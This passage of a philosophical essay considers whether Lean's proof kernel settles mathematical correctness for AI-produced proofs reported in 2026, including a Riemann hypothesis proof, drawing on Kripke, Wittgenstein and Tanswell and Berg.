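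Whether the kernel accepts a proof therefore depends on what the proof contains, not on how it was written. Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. An example from Tanswell and Berg helps to explain why checking the content is enough. They imagine a random number generator that happens to print 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. The list accords with the rule "add 2", although the generator wasn't following it. A proof only has to accord with the rules of logic in this way, so a model can write a correct proof while following a deviant rule, or no rule at all.

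### The proofs of 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released a model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a Lean version. The conjecture concerns large sets of equations such as x − y = 3, in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. As reproduced in Aaronson (2026), *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, it states that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy 1% of them is NP-hard if the arithmetic wraps round at a large enough number. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also provide fast methods for many other problems that seem intractable.

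In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, as the Romanian article *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* reports. Both proofs have Lean versions. The result concerns two quantities that people calculate from square tables of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

determinant = ad − bc;

permanent = ad + bc.

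There is a fast way to calculate the determinant of a larger table by adding and multiplying. The proofs establish that there is no such way to calculate the permanent.

The computer scientist Amnon Shashua said that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used for this, according to Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*. His remark fits the comparison with an alien intelligence, but it doesn't count against the proof, since the kernel checks strange and familiar steps in the same way.

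Proofs without a Lean version have a worse record. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, and the company later withdrew three. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), all three came from a group that had no Lean proofs.

Human reading has also gone better than one would expect from the reverse centaur argument. Aaronson reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent weeks studying the Unique Games proof with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. She then explained its main new idea, a type of code, in a three-hour lecture. Because the proof had a Lean version, its readers could focus on understanding why the theorem is true, which people do much better than watching for a rare mistake in an otherwise correct text.

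### What people still have to agree on

The events of 2026 support Tanswell and Berg in one respect. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem as a paper with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match. Anyone who took Lean's check of the formal proof as a check of the paper's argument was therefore mistaken.

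But Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem. Any valid formal proof can show that a theorem is true, provided that its *statement* matches the theorem, even if the proof doesn't faithfully translate an ordinary one. Tanswell and Berg themselves quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who says that a model's unreliability doesn't matter if it writes formal proofs of theorems that people have already stated. They concede in a note that the danger depends on whether the system checks a proof against a particular theorem, but they worry that a model could still trivialise both the proof and the theorem.

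This can happen with a sign as simple as a minus. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers equals ordinary subtraction when the first number is at least as large as the second, and gives 0 otherwise, so Lean accepts 3 − 5 = 0. The function closely resembles quus, but its designers chose it on purpose because the natural numbers don't include −2. A person who reads the minus sign in the usual way could misunderstand a theorem, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

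The largest test so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean. He used a formal statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where it takes up a single line. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that line, and two separate tools confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge's code proved. The line relies on other definitions, such as that of the zeta function, which people also had to get right.

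People also have to accept the axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One of them is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick a member of any non-empty collection without giving a way to find it. Most mathematicians accept this axiom. A minority, known as constructivists, would want a different proof, and no computer can show that they are wrong to want one.

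Finally, the checker has to work. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a bug in its kernel, according to a report that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers issued a fix an hour after someone reported the bug. The Lean website says that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", which was untrue while it had this bug.

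Mathematicians reduce this risk by running a proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. One bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. However, according to the release notes for Lean (2026), Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit this bug together with an unrelated one in another checker. The Riemann proof passed every checker people tried. Two of these checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks at MIT, put the probability of something odd at approximately zero.

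Tanswell and Berg could reply that this is still a probability, as with the Miller–Rabin test, and confidence in the result does depend partly on evidence about machines. But a run of Miller–Rabin doesn't prove that the number is prime, whereas the Lean file is a proof, and the evidence concerns whether the checkers processed it correctly. Long human proofs need similar evidence. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, and Tanswell and Berg say that even its contributors believe it contains many errors, though they trust that experts could fix them. If the classification counts as a proof, it is hard to see why the Lean file shouldn't.

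A mathematician can rule out a trivial theorem or an extra assumption without becoming a reverse centaur, a person who serves as a machine's assistant. For the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician has to read one line, the definitions behind it and a list of three axioms, rather than all 17 million lines, and rely on checkers that other people have examined.

### A proof that nobody can take in

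Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it unreadable. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, who complains that mathematics is about why something is true and that this proof doesn't explain that at all.

Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can grasp and verify it as a whole. Tanswell and Berg trace the discussion back to Wittgenstein's *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. He wanted a proof to be something we can take in and copy exactly, so that we can be certain whether we have the same proof twice. We can't take in the Riemann proof, but we can easily copy it exactly. Xataka reports that dozens of people compiled it and got the same file, and that the copy MIT rebuilt in isolation was identical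 byte for byte.

Wittgenstein was thinking partly of Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive arithmetic from logic. In Russell's notation, even a modest sum becomes a formula so long that a reader has to count its symbols to check it. Wittgenstein concluded that the reader would be relying on ordinary counting and adding to trust a formula that was supposed to be the foundation for both. Similarly, if a new version of Lean certified that 68 + 57 = 5, people would look for a bug in Lean rather than revise their arithmetic.

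In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) distinguish a proof's formal correctness from its epistemic value, which Tanswell and Berg tend to conflate. A proof has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles proofs play in mathematics, and Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. On that view, the Riemann hypothesis can count as proved while Radziwiłł is still entitled to want a better proof.

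### Does the checker settle what is correct?

Meaning finitists hold that a community decides each new application of a rule, but nobody decided anything about most of Alpöge's 17 million lines. Once people had agreed on the statement, the axioms and the checkers, they ran the programs to find out whether the proof was valid, and the check could have failed. A finitist can answer that people still decide whether to accept what a program prints, and that they refused to accept the Collatz result in July.

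That refusal seems different from the council's ruling on electric scooters. The bug let the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including 1 = 2, so the developers could not reasonably have decided to keep it. They also didn't think their decision made the disproof of the Collatz conjecture invalid. It was already invalid during the three days when the kernel accepted it.

The bug also counts against identifying the standard with the checker's own dispositions. The kernel did what its code made it do, but as Kripke argued about machines in general, its behaviour doesn't determine which of its outputs are faults. If a second checker disagrees with the first, someone still has to work out which is wrong by consulting the rules that both were meant to apply.

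Kripke's sceptic can also question what Lean's rules mean. He can propose a logic that matches Lean's for every proof of up to 100 million lines but counts any longer text as a proof of whatever its author likes. Every check that anyone has run on the Riemann proof fits this logic as well as it fits Lean's. The developers' written rules contain no such exception, but the sceptic can question what "every step" means, as he did with "carry". Formal proofs that a checker is sound don't help, because they are also written in signs whose meaning he can question.

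Lean doesn't solve Kripke's paradox, but it fits better with the view that agreement is a condition of having a standard than with the view that agreement is the standard. Tanswell and Berg think that mathematical knowledge depends on mathematicians' widespread agreement in judgement, and they fear that models don't share it. With Lean, people have to judge far fewer things. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. After four years, its twelve referees were only 99% sure it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write a formal proof so that a machine could check every step.

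A person must make the final judgement about whether a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis matches what Riemann conjectured. A program can compare the statement in Mathlib with another formal statement, but someone would then have to check that one against the conjecture.
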